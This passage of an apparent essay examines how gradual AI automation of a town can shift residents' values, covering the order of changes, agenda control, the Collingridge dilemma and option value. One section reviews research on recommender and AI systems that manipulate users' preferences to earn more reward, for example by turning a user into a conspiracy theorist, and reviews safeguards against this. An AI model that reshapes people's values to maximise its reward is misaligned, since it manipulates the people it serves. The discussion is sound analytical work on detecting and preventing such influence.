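The first term is how well she could have done at the start without the adviser, and the second is how well her present way of acting can be expected to turn out. The model scores both by the values she had at the start, so the standard does not change as she comes to depend on the advice. The model covers a person who keeps her goals but loses the ability to pursue them. Changes in the goals themselves are left to future work.

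Comparing the current state with the starting point reveals drift but doesn't determine where to stop. Quinn's self-torturer can compare his setting with 0 every week and still find the next step worth taking. This is the argument for setting a limit beforehand. The philosopher Michael Bratman advised the self-torturer to decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25, and to keep to it because he would regret giving up the plan. Bratman thought that a self-torturer who broke this resolution would have little reason to expect to keep a later one. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could go on to 26 and stop there, with more money and no noticeable extra pain.

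Their objection is reasonable for one person in full control of his choices, but a town's council changes every few years. If one council goes one step past the limit, the next can cite that as a precedent. An arbitrary limit is still useful because everybody can see when somebody crosses it, but the people who set it know the least about what lies ahead. The council could therefore allow changes to the limit, but only at a review held some time after the latest stage, and never in the same vote as the next stage.

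Such a review should ask residents whether they accept the whole town as it now is, and leave the next office to a separate decision. The Amish review of the Ordnung is similar, but it did not keep out cell phones, which members compared with the business telephones they already had. A regular review is of limited use if the reviewers' baseline has shifted along with everyone else's.

Records can help with that. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old fishermen's stories seriously because the stories described seas that no working scientist had seen. The town would do best to keep raw material, such as recordings of meetings and the full text of complaints and replies. A yearly rating of how fairly the council treats people would be less useful, because the raters' idea of fairness might change over time. The town could then remove the dates from a hundred old complaints and a hundred recent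 ones, mix them together, and ask people in another town which residents got a proper hearing. Those people did not live through the change, so they are not used to it in the same way. But they have habits of their own, and if every town has automated at the same pace, the council will find no outsiders to ask.

### When drift is improvement

All of these checks treat distance from the starting point as a warning sign, but moral improvement also takes people a long way from where they began. In Gallup polls, American approval of interracial marriage rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. The change was gradual, and most people in 1958 would have rejected the end result, so it fits the definition of drift. A review based on the values of 1958 would have flagged the change decade after decade. The essay critical of gradual disempowerment similarly argues that people are often selfish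 and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a better-motivated AI system could be a grave mistake.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check whether people resist a change merely because it is a change. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is best. If she can't, she may have status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Bostrom and Ord applied this test to proposals for making people more intelligent, whose opponents rarely want to make people less intelligent.

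They add a second version for people who do have an explanation, such as the burden of changing. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors can prevent this with a treatment that permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and intelligence will rise above the original level unless somebody undoes the treatment. Few people would want to undo it, which suggests that the higher level was better all along and that people had been objecting to the change itself.

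The town council can ask opponents of automation whether they would like residents to make more decisions. If the opponents reject that too, they may have good reasons. For example, residents have arranged their working weeks around the current number of meetings, and handing decisions to a machine may be harder to undo than holding an extra meeting. Without such a reason, they seem to object only because they are attached to the way things are now.

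Status quo bias explains why people might reject a good change in advance and then refuse to give it up, as some of Stockholm's drivers may have done. It also helps explain why people so quickly come to defend each new stage. But it cannot explain the self-torturer, who leaves the status quo a thousand times in a row. The reversal test also cannot settle which of two generations is right. Residents of the fully automated town may also want neither more automation nor less, and they would fail the test just as their parents did. The test even applies to a review with a fixed baseline, because the council would have to explain why the values people held in the starting year should be the best.

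One way to tell improvement from unwanted drift is to show people the whole path, using good records of where it began, and ask whether they would go back. The self-torturer would pay everything he has to return to setting 0, but very few Americans who learn what people thought in 1958 want to think that way again. This test, too, fails if manipulation has shaped the values people use to judge.

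## How the order of changes shapes what people come to want

Good records show people where they started, but not where they would be if the changes had come in a different order. Joan's council started with road repairs and left the schools until last. If it had started with the schools, residents might have come to the budget question with different values and answered it differently. So a planner who chooses the order of the stages can influence the values people use to judge the later ones, even when the planner describes every stage honestly and people freely approve each one.

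### The same changes in two orders

Suppose Joan and her neighbours care about ease and independence, and give each a weight of 0.5. The planner has three changes to offer. In change X, an AI system runs the household. In change Y, residents train in practical skills such as cooking and repairs. In change Z, the AI system also runs their personal affairs, such as their money and correspondence. If *w* is the weight on independence, and ease has the remaining weight, a change scores

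(1 − *w*) × ease + *w* × independence

Residents approve any change that scores above zero. Living with X makes independence matter less to them, so *w* falls to 0.3, while living with Y makes it matter more, so *w* rises to 0.7. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, the effects of different changes add up, and Z does not alter the weights again.

| Change | Ease | Independence | Score at the start (*w* = 0.5) | Score after living with X (*w* = 0.3) | Score after living with Y (*w* = 0.7) |
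|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +4 | −3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| Y | −2 | +3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Z | +2 | −4 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| X and Z | +6 | −7 | −0.5 | +2.1 | −3.1 |
| X and Y | +2 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

At the start, residents find X and Y (the training) equally good and Z unacceptable. If the planner offers X first, residents approve it and come to care less about independence. They then narrowly approve Z and turn down Y, which they would have accepted a year earlier. If the planner offers Y first, residents approve it, come to care more about independence, and turn down both X and Z.

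Residents would have rejected X and Z as a package under their original weights, scoring it −0.5. Those who end up with both score the package +2.1, while those who took the training would score it −3.1. Both groups are content and each thinks the other made a mistake, so asking them how they feel does not show which order was better. The change in weights might be real learning. Residents who live with X may discover that independence mattered less than they had supposed, but they have tried only one of the two changes that could have taught them about it.

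X and Y together score highest under the original weights, at +1.0, but neither order leads to that result. The planner could reach it by offering both in a single stage. Dividing a change into smaller parts usually makes it easier to judge, but here it keeps people from getting the option they wanted most.

The order matters only if a stage moves values far enough that people reject a change they would otherwise have approved. Residents turn down Y once *w* falls below 0.4, and X once it rises above about 0.57. If living with X lowered *w* only to 0.45 and living with Y raised it only to 0.55, they would approve both changes in either order and still refuse Z. Most American adults' attitudes barely changed over the four years that Kiley and Vaisey studied, so many orderings probably make little difference. The risk that order will affect what people approve is greater on new subjects, where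 they have no settled opinions yet.

### Agenda control when values stay fixed

Order can matter even if nobody's values change, as long as people disagree. Agenda control is the power to influence an outcome by choosing which options people vote on and in what order. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers voters who judge policies by how close they are to their own ideal. When policies differ in more than one respect, a majority usually prefers some other policy to whichever one is chosen, and a chain of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences and shows that an agenda can generally reach virtually any outcome, even one that is worse for everybody than some alternative.

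In an invented example, three districts, A, B and C, share $90,000 equally, and each district's delegate votes for whatever gives her district more. The chair proposes $45,000 each for A and B and nothing for C, and A and B vote yes. The chair then proposes $80,000 for A, nothing for B and $10,000 for C, and A and C vote yes. Finally, the chair proposes $20,000 for each district and wastes the remaining $30,000. B and C vote yes because both gain. Every delegate voted honestly and every proposal passed two to one, but each district ends up with $10,000 less than it had at the start.

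The trick works because the delegates look only one vote ahead. If B's delegate had seen the second vote coming, she might have refused the first. Even with short-sighted voters, the chair's power is limited in practice. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that it is much easier to move votes of this kind towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

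A unanimity rule, like the one in Amish districts, would have stopped the chair at the first vote. It would not have helped Joan and her neighbours, because they had identical values and agreed at every step. A real planner could use both the disagreement between people that the chair exploits and the disagreement between people's earlier and later values that benefits the planner in the household example.

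### Why approved improvements need not run in circles

If values change with each stage, people might approve one change after another and end up back where they began. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker worked out when this cannot happen. In his *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), a person has adaptive preferences if she tends to favour whatever she already has. More exactly, if she prefers *y* to *x* while she is used to *x*, she must still prefer *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. For example, if she lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after she moves there. This definition is broader than Elster's because it applies whether or not she is aware of the process and whether or not her options were limited.

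Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if the person prefers each new situation to the previous one, judging by the preferences she has at that point. He proved that, under certain assumptions, adaptive preferences rule out improvement sequences that return to their start. The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for the case where a number *U* can measure how satisfied she is, and where she is most satisfied with any situation once she is used to it. Then

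*U*(Paris, used to Paris) ≥ *U*(Paris, used to Berlin) > *U*(Berlin, used to Berlin)

Her satisfaction rises when she moves and does not fall as she settles in. The same is true of every later move she approves, so no series of such moves can bring her back to Berlin. Her satisfaction there would have to be higher than it was before she left.

Von Weizsäcker's theorem assumes quantities that can vary smoothly, such as how much of each good a person buys. He shows that with only three separate options, somebody with adaptive preferences can still go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Social change often happens in discrete stages, so the theorem does not guarantee that a town will avoid such a cycle.

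Even without circles, the order of changes can decide where people end up. Someone who always walks uphill never returns to the same spot, but the summit she reaches depends on the slope she takes. The household example has no circles. Residents who live with X come to like X more, as the condition requires, and residents who live with Y come to like Y more. The two groups end up in different places, and no series of approved steps among these changes leads from one to the other.

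Von Weizsäcker discusses this possibility himself. A consumer with a fixed budget may have two stable patterns of spending, one better than the other, with a "watershed" between them. Her habits lead her towards whichever pattern is on her side of the watershed. An advertiser can profit by pushing her across it into the worse pattern, and von Weizsäcker would count advertising as illegitimate if it keeps her there. He suggests that countries get stuck in a similar way, since the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care.

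His test is promising for planners too, but it requires a way to rank the two results. In his model, one pattern is better because a series of improvements, perhaps helped by borrowed money, leads to it from the other. The household example has no such series, so the test cannot be used to tell which order wronged the residents.

Von Weizsäcker also sees a benefit in getting ahead of people's preferences. A majority may reject a new product in advance and then buy it eagerly, and he credits entrepreneurs such as Steve Jobs with anticipating this. He asks why the preferences people had before a change should be the true ones, which is a fair challenge to anyone who judges a path only by the values at its start. But customers can individually decline a product, while a town that has handed its affairs to an AI system may have no such choice. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*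 (2014), he argues that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. If so, the same adaptation that stabilizes a good institution would also stabilize whatever resulted from the planner's order of changes.

### AI systems that shift preferences

Reformers often put popular measures first to win support for harder ones. An AI planner could do something similar without anyone intending it, because some values are easier to satisfy than others. Researchers have studied this mostly in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts to show people.

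In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated a recommender's users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. At each step the recommender showed a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's tastes shifted slightly. The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable and therefore easier to please. They then trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long run and another to maximise it only at the next step.

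The long-run recommender drove most users' tastes to a single region, and the short-run one did the same to a lesser degree. The long-run recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, and the short-run one scored 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same items by users' initial tastes, the short-run recommender scored 1.99 and the long-run one scored −0.08, so its items would have been worthless to users before their tastes changed.

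The researchers then trained a long-run recommender that was also rewarded for choosing items users would have valued with their initial tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items. Engagement fell to 5.28, and the score by initial tastes rose to 6.21. Some of this success came from the experiment's design, because the simulation gave recommenders an incentive to shift tastes and the researchers graded the new recommender on the same measures they had trained it with. Still, the experiment shows that a system can sharply reduce its influence on preferences while keeping much of its engagement.

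*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Developers usually train systems to maximise a fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. In the paper's model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. If the system adds up these scores, each based on what Bob wants at the time, converting him gives a positive total from the third step onwards.

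In the household example, a planner that maximised residents' satisfaction as they felt it at the time would offer X first, because that order leads to a lasting score of +2.1 and the other leads to +1.5. Pursuing this goal would weaken residents' independence even if the planner did not intend it.

A system that plans further ahead can have more reason to change people's values. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two sets of values and irreversible change, that a system will change people if the new values allow a higher average reward and it plans far enough ahead. Gradual transformation may last for decades, which gives such a system more time to benefit from changing people. But planning only for the short term does not reliably prevent harmful influence. A short-sighted recommender chooses clickbait because it gets clicks immediately, while a far-sighted one may not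 because clickbait later erodes users' trust.

They compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count, and find a fault in each. If only the final preferences count, the system is free to influence people in almost any way. They suggest that this resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers. If only the initial preferences count, the system may hold people to views they would have outgrown. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because by then people may say they want to stay as they are. Stepwise approval has the same weakness, since each stage after the first relies on the approval of people whom the previous stage has already changed.

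Initial preferences can also lead somebody to a life he will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

### Barring the planner from profiting by influence

One safeguard is to give the planner nothing to gain from changing people's values. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify what they want for it and deliberate interference can easily harm it. When their system compares actions, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default. The system can still respond to real changes in that part, but it gets no reward for causing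 them.

In a test of the new objective, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while an agent with the new objective takes the long path and earns 1. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent with the new objective takes the short path.

The household planner would behave similarly. It would get no credit for making Z acceptable, and X and Y both score +0.5, so it would have no reason to put either first. If it started with X because the equipment happened to be ready, residents would come to care less about independence, and the planner would then offer them Z.

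Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in a simulated recommender whose users, by assumption, grew more interested in whatever they saw. The new objective slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, without much loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. They point out that their method is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. This condition is doubtful when a single ordinary stage can change what people want.

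A council could limit influence directly, whatever the planner's motives. In Kanwal and Tran (2026), *Constructive Alignment*, the proposal is to compare people's expected values under an AI system's plan with their expected values under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, a plan is allowed only if

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps ≤ *B*

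where δ and *B* are limits that somebody has to choose. In the household example, suppose the baseline weight stays at 0.5 and δ is 0.05. Both X and Y as described would break the limit. Milder versions that kept *w* between 0.45 and 0.55 would comply, and if they still gave the same ease and independence, residents would approve both in either order and refuse Z.

Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch with no experiments. Their second limit adds up the distance over time, so even a small lasting change will eventually use up any fixed allowance. The limits also don't distinguish improvement from manipulation, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard where people's existing values involve addiction or discrimination. They add a requirement that people endorse the path when they look back on it, but residents who reach X and Z would endorse it at +2.1.

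Carroll and colleagues would apply a stricter rule, allowing only plans that score at least as well as doing nothing under every set of values a person might come to hold. Neither X nor Y passes alone, because living with either one turns people against the other. X and Y together pass at all three weights, with scores of +1.0, +1.4 and +0.6. Here the rule selects the result that residents wanted at the start and that neither order could reach. Often, though, no plan passes. Bob's two sets of values are completely opposed on conspiracy theories, so under this rule the system should do nothing.

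### Testing a different order

The council could also test whether the order matters by offering X first in one district and Y first in another, chosen by lottery, and comparing the results. If both districts reach the same result, residents' approval of it means more, because it did not depend on the order. If the results differ, the planner's choice of order did much to determine them. The council would still have to choose between them, and by then residents of one district may have grown attached to something the town would have refused.

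A town can't test many orders. Ten stages can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, and trying different orders in neighbouring districts wouldn't give a clean comparison, because residents talk to one another. Forecasts could narrow the choice. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past behaviour, and it predicted reasonably well how simulated users' tastes would shift under a recommender it had no data on. The model was less accurate for the most manipulative recommender. On a score combining engagement with two measures based on users' earlier or undisturbed tastes, it predicted 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, though it still ranked the recommenders correctly. Forecasts of how real people will change over decades would presumably be much worse.

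An easier test is to ask residents about all the later changes before and after each stage. In the household example, support for the training would fall sharply after residents had lived with X, although nobody had tried the training or learned anything new about it. The council would then know that living with X had turned residents against the training. It could offer the training before X became too familiar, or have residents vote on both together.

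### Letting residents choose the order

Letting residents choose the order would take some power away from the planner. But residents who looked only at the first step would have no reason to prefer either order, since X and Y score the same. A trivial advantage, such as a discount on the equipment, could decide which town they ended up living in. They would need to know where each order is likely to lead. They would then compare −0.5 with +0.5, using their original weights, and choose to start with the training or ask for both changes at once.

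Letting residents vote on the order in advance is probably the most useful of the safeguards, because they choose with the values they have before anyone has changed them. It also requires the planner to publish its forecasts, which outsiders can check. But somebody has to decide which orders appear on the ballot. If residents disagree, McKelvey's result applies to votes on the order as much as to votes on the changes. Residents who choose an order for the next forty years are also choosing for children who will have no say until most of the stages are over.

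### Why no order is neutral

One objection to all these safeguards is that every order influences people's values. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions are "never neutral", because they make some actions easier and so affect what people learn to do and want. Choosing the order by lottery would not avoid this, since the residents would still end up in one town or the other if the household planner tossed a coin. Leaving everything as it is would also influence people, who would go on learning to value what they have.

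Some orders can still be more acceptable than others, even though nobody can find a neutral one. Choosing the order by lottery at least prevents the planner from putting one change first to win approval for a later one. A planner can also start with the changes that affect values least, so that people judge as many proposals as possible before their values shift much. This favours changes that suit people's existing values, and residents with good reason to outgrow those values would have to wait longer. The council should explain this drawback to residents when it asks them to approve the order.

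## Whether a change can be undone once its effects are known

Gradual transformation is meant to let people go back if a stage turns out badly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known reason to doubt that they can in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, people can easily change or stop a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

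Changes that become harder to undo over time are a particular threat to gradual transformation, because while residents spend a few winters learning how the AI system treats their streets, the town adapts to the system. The town council can learn more from a longer trial, but going back afterward is harder. A trial is useful only if the important effects appear before going back becomes too difficult.

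### Lead in petrol

Collingridge studied this problem using the example of the lead that oil companies added to petrol. In early car engines, fuel often ignited at the wrong moment, a problem called knocking. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Vaclav Smil, lists three ways to prevent it. Engineers could keep the engine's compression low, which wasted fuel, build smaller, more efficient engines that ran on better fuel, or mix an additive into the fuel. General Motors researchers found in 1921 that a lead compound prevented knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. *ETHYL*, a history of the dispute over leaded petrol, recounts that workers who made the compound died in 1924.

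Abandoning leaded petrol would still have been fairly easy in the mid-1920s, when some American cities and states banned it. At a conference in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, he predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that people would not notice in time. He expected that by the time they did, drivers would own large numbers of cars that could run on nothing else.

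Carmakers designed engines with higher compression, which needed the lead additive, and refiners had little reason to invest in making good petrol without it. For decades regulators relied on one leading authority, Robert Kehoe, for a safe level of lead exposure, and his level was wrong. Collingridge used Kehoe as an example of what happens when a few experts dominate a field.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman began publishing results from the milk teeth of thousands of children. Sutton reports in Chemistry World that children in congested cities had up to five times as much lead in them as children in the suburbs, and that the more exposed children scored four points lower on IQ tests on average. The lead industry's association asked Congress to drop or delay its planned legislation.

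The United States got rid of leaded petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Most new American cars had converters from the mid-1970s, so their owners had to buy unleaded fuel. As old cars wore out, fewer drivers needed leaded petrol. The country banned it for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it at the pump, stopped in 2021.

This history fits the second half of the dilemma much better than the first. Reversing the change took decades, but Henderson had described the danger well within two years of the first sale. He lacked proof of what small doses do to children, and no authority was willing to act without it.

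### Sources of entrenchment

Investment is the most obvious reason a change becomes hard to undo. If a town has paid for an AI system that should last fifteen years, scrapping it after three means paying again for something the town already has. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, and it then grows because consumers adjust to the plentiful supply. The town's council could do the same by buying a system large enough to run the permits, budget and schools as well as the roads. The unused capacity would make each later expansion look cheap, and residents' approval of those expansions would seem to confirm the forecast that the capacity would be needed.

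Other systems also come to depend on the new one, as engines did on leaded fuel. Builders write software that sends applications straight to the permit system, and banks start to base loans on its decisions. Gradual transformation adds more dependencies because later stages depend on earlier ones. If every automated office exchanges information with every other, *n* offices have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so two offices have one connection and ten have 45. Taking back control of the roads is therefore simplest after the first stage, when residents have seen the least of automation's effects on the town.

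The loss of skills is harder to notice. If a tenth of the staff who can plan road repairs leave each year and the council trains nobody new, fewer than half remain after seven years and about a third after ten. Those who remain are out of practice. Storing the old records costs the council almost nothing, but it can maintain skills only by paying people to do work that a machine does more cheaply, and that expense is easy to cut.

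Once a system is in place, organized interests form around it. The company that runs it has a contract to protect and knows exactly what it would lose if the system were removed. Residents who would be better off without the system may each be losing only a little, and may not know it. Parson, a professor of environmental law, describes this pattern in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where he argues that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone.

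Finally, people's values may adapt until they no longer want to go back. Investment, dependent systems, lost skills and organized interests make going back harder, but a change in values removes the reason to try. It is also the only one of the five obstacles that may not be a problem, if Joan has learned that the AI system is fairer. But if she has only got used to it, the town has lost the person most likely to object.

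### Collingridge's remedy

People who cite the dilemma often omit Collingridge's proposed response. Since people will make mistakes, he argued, they should prefer technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. They should also prefer technologies that tolerate error, so that a wrong choice would leave them only slightly worse off than the right one, and they should keep several options in use so that they never depend on one. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

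He favoured many small units over a few large ones. He studied nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, and found the same warning signs in them: long construction times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. These features can make a technology cheaper to run if it works, but they make mistakes much more expensive.

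An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the council can buy one large system for every office or a small separate system for each. If the choice turns out to be a mistake, the loss is

(years to notice + years to replace) × yearly harm + cost of replacement

Either mistake does $0.4 million of harm a year. With the large system, the council needs three years to notice the mistake and two more to replace the system, at a cost of $3 million, so it loses $5 million in total. With the small systems, it needs one year to notice and half a year to replace the faulty one for $0.2 million, so it loses $0.8 million. If there is no mistake, the large system saves $3 million over ten years and the small ones save $2 million. The large system is therefore better on average only if the chance of a mistake is below about 19 percent. Collingridge was concerned with decisions where nobody can estimate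 this chance, but the council can still ask whether it is more than about 81 percent sure that the large system is not a mistake.

This is good advice for a single stage, but it helps less with drift, because the town could easily correct each stage and still never decide to correct their combined effect. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, by Liebert and Schmidt (2010), raises the opposite worry, that people who applied his criteria strictly might never develop a new technology. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people real influence. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. A veto over starting a stage protects residents, but if the veto also covered ending a stage, the company with the contract could use it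 to keep the stage going.

### Whether the dilemma is as severe as it sounds

Experience since 1980 has been more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. Parson argues that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A factory process may be new to engineers, but they know what its smoke contains and what that does to lungs. Late control is often possible too. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Regulators lost at first but won later, as the problem grew and the remedies improved. Collingridge considered civilian nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it among the successes because its operators built precautions into the equipment and training from the start. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins.

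These replies are strong on safety but should reassure a gradualist less. Regulators made cars cleaner without giving residents any way to return to a town built for walking. Most of these successes repaired a technology that stayed in use, but a town that regrets automation may want to get rid of it. Changes in what people value also fall among the cases Parson found hardest to control: those where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour around an invention, as with smartphones, and those where the technology is too varied to define, as with AI.

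Kudina and Verbeek examined such a change in *Ethics from Within* (2019). They describe a moral version of the dilemma, in which a technology may alter the values people use to judge it before they know what it does. They propose studying values as they change. They analyzed online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display that Google first sold to a limited group of users in 2013, to see how people gave privacy new meanings as they argued about it. The town could do the same by recording how residents talk about fairness during the first months of a stage, while the old meaning is still in use. However, online discussions include only people who choose to comment, and many of them had probably never worn the glasses. The method can show a council that a value is changing, but the council still has to decide whether the change is good.

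In *A forensics of wishing*, the philosopher Nordmann objects to looking for a solution to the dilemma, because he thinks that anyone who expects to solve it is treating the future as something to design. A gradualist can accept part of this, since the destination is supposed to remain open, but a town still has to decide whether to keep its old records.

### Chatbots in schools

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman gave chatbots in secondary schools as an example of something that might be impossible to roll back. Three years later, the two largest school districts in the United States tried to roll back their use.

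Los Angeles and New York City schools had both tried restricting chatbots before they imposed their AI moratoriums, at a time when hardly anyone knew what chatbots would do to schools. In *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. Officials had acted while ChatGPT was easy to control, but they began to give up that control before they had learned much about its effects.

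In March 2026 New York told teachers to use caution in deciding when students could use AI. Many parents protested, and thousands signed a petition for a moratorium. In September the city announced a one-year pause on generative AI for students through eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children or about two thirds of enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). The pause covers chatbots, AI tutors and instructional programs (Taitt, *No AI until high school*). High school students keep limited access. Teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages, but may not use AI to grade work or counsel students in crisis. The city exempted assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*).

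The Los Angeles school district used software to block all generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets. This surprised parents and even the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The district had little AI of its own to remove, because Ed, the AI platform it launched in March 2024, had already failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

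Both districts could act quickly because chatbots were not yet firmly established in schools. Fewer than four years had passed since ChatGPT appeared, so most teachers had taught without it and could do so again. Parents remembered schools without chatbots, and in New York the best organized group wanted chatbots removed. More than half of the City Council had signed a letter calling for a halt to expanded AI use in classrooms.

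There is little evidence on compliance. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*, points out that students can still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own devices at home. A log of blocked requests on school laptops would miss essays written that way. The districts have shown that a school can withdraw a tool from its classrooms, which is more than Acemoglu and Lensman's example suggested, but not that anyone can stop students from using it elsewhere. Even the classroom ban may not last, because New York's pause has an end date and officials will have to decide again within a year.

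### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced fewer practical obstacles than the schools because it ran ChatGPT on its own computers and could remove a model for everyone at once. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of its release because users complained that it made the model flatter them. The previous version was still available, and users had had little time to grow attached to the new one.

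In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where people had used it for more than a year. Many protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, with about two weeks' notice and despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

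That figure may understate how common the attachment was, because people who used ChatGPT for free could no longer choose GPT-4o. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent could also mean hundreds of thousands of people. The two withdrawals in 2025 also differed in that users disliked the April update, while many loved the older model. Still, about fifteen months of use was enough for a minority to force a large company to change its plans, at least for half a year.

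The episode also raises the question of who can reverse a change. OpenAI could withdraw the model against its users' wishes, and users couldn't keep it running themselves. In the imagined town, the council or its supplier might be able to reverse a stage at any time, even if residents who wanted to reverse it could not. Gradual transformation is supposed to give the power to reverse a change to the people who live with it.

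### When to call a stage reversible

A council should call a stage reversible only if the stage meets four conditions, and the council should test them both before the stage begins and while it is running.

| Condition | Before the stage begins | While the stage is running |
|---|---|---|
| Technical means | The council keeps the old system and records in usable form, and publishes the cost and time of restoring them. | Staff switch back to the old system for a week each year. |
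| Skills | Enough people can do the work without the new system. | They handle a share of real cases, and the council checks the quality of their work. |
| Institutions | Residents can trigger a reversal, the council has set aside money for it, and the supplier cannot block it. | Permission for the stage expires on a fixed date unless residents renew it. |
| The wish to go back | Residents write down what results would make them want to reverse the stage. | Some residents live under the old arrangement for part of each year and report on both. |

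The expiry date in the third condition works like Stockholm's pause before its vote on the congestion charge. The fourth condition requires that somebody still knows the alternative well enough to be able to want it, and that the council would hear if they did. It can be met even if nobody wants to return, since residents may have good reason to be satisfied.

A stage that meets all four conditions in its first year may fail one of them later. The council could publish a date after which it will stop calling the stage reversible. If restoring the road committee requires at least half of the original staff, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, that date comes between six and seven years after the handover. Residents would need to hold their last vote on going back before then, or pay to train new staff.

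## How much waiting is worth when people learn as they go

Keeping a road committee in practice costs the town money every year, and the town gets only the ability to go back in return. Economists use the term "option value" for what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, and they can calculate it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop wild land that it could never restore. Claude Henry published a similar argument that year. They showed that people who expect to learn more have an extra reason to delay decisions they cannot undo. In Arrow and Fisher's model, this holds even for people who don't mind taking risks.

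### A two-period example

Suppose a town is considering a change that would last for two periods of a few years each. The change has an 80 percent chance of being good, worth +10 a period, and a 20 percent chance of being bad, worth −30 a period. On average it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a period. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity a benefit counts the same in either period.

If the town adopts the change at once and can never undo it, it gets 2 in each period, or 4 in total. If it waits while researchers finish a study that shows whether the change is good, it adopts the change in the second period only if it is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the town can adopt the change now and drop it later, it gets 2 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 10 in total.

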